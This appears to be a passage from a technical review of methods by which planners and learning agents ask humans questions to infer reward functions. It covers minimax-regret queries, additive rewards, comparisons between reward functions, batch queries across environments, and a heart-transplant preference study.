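Both strategies failed on "diamond" MDPs, which were built to expose a weakness. In these problems, exponentially many shortest routes lead to the goal, and each crosses one state of uncertain reward. Strategies that pick a state by its gap and its visits had difficulty finding useful advice off the current path. Advice worked well when the user named both an action and its intended outcome, such as taking a certain road in order to see the canyon. A navigation system told only to take that road might leave it at the first junction.

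### Larger problems and structured rewards

A planner that asks questions has to recompute minimax regret after every answer. Regan and Boutilier's partial list of nondominated policies makes this fast enough for a conversation. They tested it on a model of a system that uses prompts to guide people with dementia through a 14-step task such as washing their hands. A caregiver answers questions about 12 unknown reward parameters, including how bad a delay or an intrusive prompt is. The list held less than 5% of the relevant policies, so each computation took at most a second.

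Regan and Boutilier compared a fixed list of policies with one that the program updated during the ten seconds allowed for each answer. With the updated list, the bound on regret fell to 20% of its initial level after about 12 queries, and the planner found the optimal policy after about 60. The fixed list needed almost 35 queries to reach 20%, and it stalled at about 18% after 40. The bound includes the error from policies missing from the list, and more answers from the caregiver do not add those policies.

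The number of questions needed depends on how many numbers describe the reward. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, developed query strategies for rewards that are sums of separate terms, one for each attribute of the state. With ten attributes of three values each, there are 59,049 states but only 30 numbers to ask about. They evaluated the approach on server allocation and assistive technology. It relies on the reward having this form. If a delay is much worse when the person being assisted is already distressed, separate terms for delay and distress cannot express that, and no answer about either term will reveal it.

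### Asking designers to compare reward functions

Inverse reward design could not determine whether Alice, the flight shopper, would pay more to avoid an overnight flight. Mindermann and colleagues have her choose between reward functions that the program selects. In their example, she chooses between two functions that both ignore stops, one leading to a \$6 overnight flight and the other to an \$8 daytime flight. Neither is the nonstop flight she wants, but her choice of the \$8 flight shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more to her than saving \$2.

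The program picks the set of functions $Q$ whose answer $w$ it expects to be most informative about the true reward $r^*$:

$$H[\,w \mid Q\,] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\,H[\,w \mid Q, r^*\,].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the program cannot predict the answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the true reward, which comes from noise in Alice's judgement. If she has no preference between two options, her answer is unpredictable but carries no information, and the two terms cancel.

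Searching every possible query is too slow, so the program adds one function at a time. In the experiments, this did as well as a search over 10,000 random queries. Another type of query fixes most of the weights and lets Alice tune one or a few. Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on choosing among 100 flights and on navigating a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After as few as five queries, even randomly chosen comparisons among a few functions led to lower regret in new environments than plain inverse reward design. Large queries did better at first because they find the best training behaviour sooner, but after that they provide little new information.

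These experiments test the questions, not the planning rules, because the agent always planned with the mean reward. The answers came from the same model of the designer that the inference assumed, which is the most favourable case. Questions about the training environment also cannot reveal the weight of a feature absent from it, such as lava.

Liampas addresses this last limit by collecting environments that the agent meets in use and asking about a batch of them at a time. The human answers each query separately for every environment in the batch. In small gridworlds, asking about a single environment brought the agent close to optimal after about 50 queries but never fully identified the true reward. The batch method identified it with far fewer:

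| Environments per batch | Planned queries per batch | Queries needed | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

It is fairer to compare answers than queries, and by that measure the saving over 50 is still large, but smaller. When Liampas asked for one answer to cover a whole batch, the method did not settle on a reward function. In another test, each new batch introduced previously absent features, and the agent needed about 40 answers to perform optimally.

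The batch method also plans cautiously while it is still learning, by penalising the variance of the reward. When the agent was very uncertain, this roughly halved the variance of its returns compared with planning on the mean, but the agent also collected much less reward. The loss disappeared at about the time the mean-reward planner also became optimal. Caution therefore reduced reward only temporarily in these tests, which is a good reason to combine it with questions. Like Mindermann and colleagues, Liampas used simulated answers.

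### Learning the reward or choosing well

Reducing regret and learning the reward function call for different questions. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that once an agent knows which of two actions is better in some state, it may have no reason to learn more about the rewards there, though a method that aims to learn the reward would keep asking. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) gives the same reason why queries chosen for maximum regret find good trajectories faster than queries chosen for information. A regret query shows the user the best trajectories for two candidate reward functions, chosen so that mistaking one function for the other would lose as much reward as possible. This requires optimising a trajectory for any candidate function, which is often impractical.

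Recent experiments mostly compare ways of choosing questions with each other or with random questions. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated human–robot system needed 958 random questions to bring its errors in predicting preferences down to 10%, compared with 563 questions chosen for information and 413 chosen by boundary lookahead. Choosing questions well helped more when the answers were noisier. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an expert demonstrated selected situations in a lunar-landing game, and selecting them to gain information or to reduce regret worked substantially better than selecting them at random.

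Evidence from real people is rarer. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people to compare the overall results of policies for allocating donor hearts, such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list. They modeled each person's values as a weighted sum of six such measures, and finding the weights took 17 to 74 comparisons, about 40 on average. In simulations before the study, their method needed fewer queries than one based on minimax regret. The goal in those simulations was to learn the weights accurately, which minimax regret was not designed to do. They note in an appendix that a small bound on regret over one set of policies does not mean that the planner has learned the person's values.

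The participants then answered ten more questions each, and the fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers. Counting near-ties, within a margin of 0.1, as correct raised the figure to 91.2%, so people were least predictable when the options were close. A planner that keeps halving an interval ends up asking mostly about close options. Zilberstein and colleagues allow for wrong answers to close questions by treating each answer as true only up to a margin of error, so that these mistakes do not exclude the person's real weights. A planner that uses bound queries could do the same by moving each bound a little less than the answer implies, but it would need to ask more questions.
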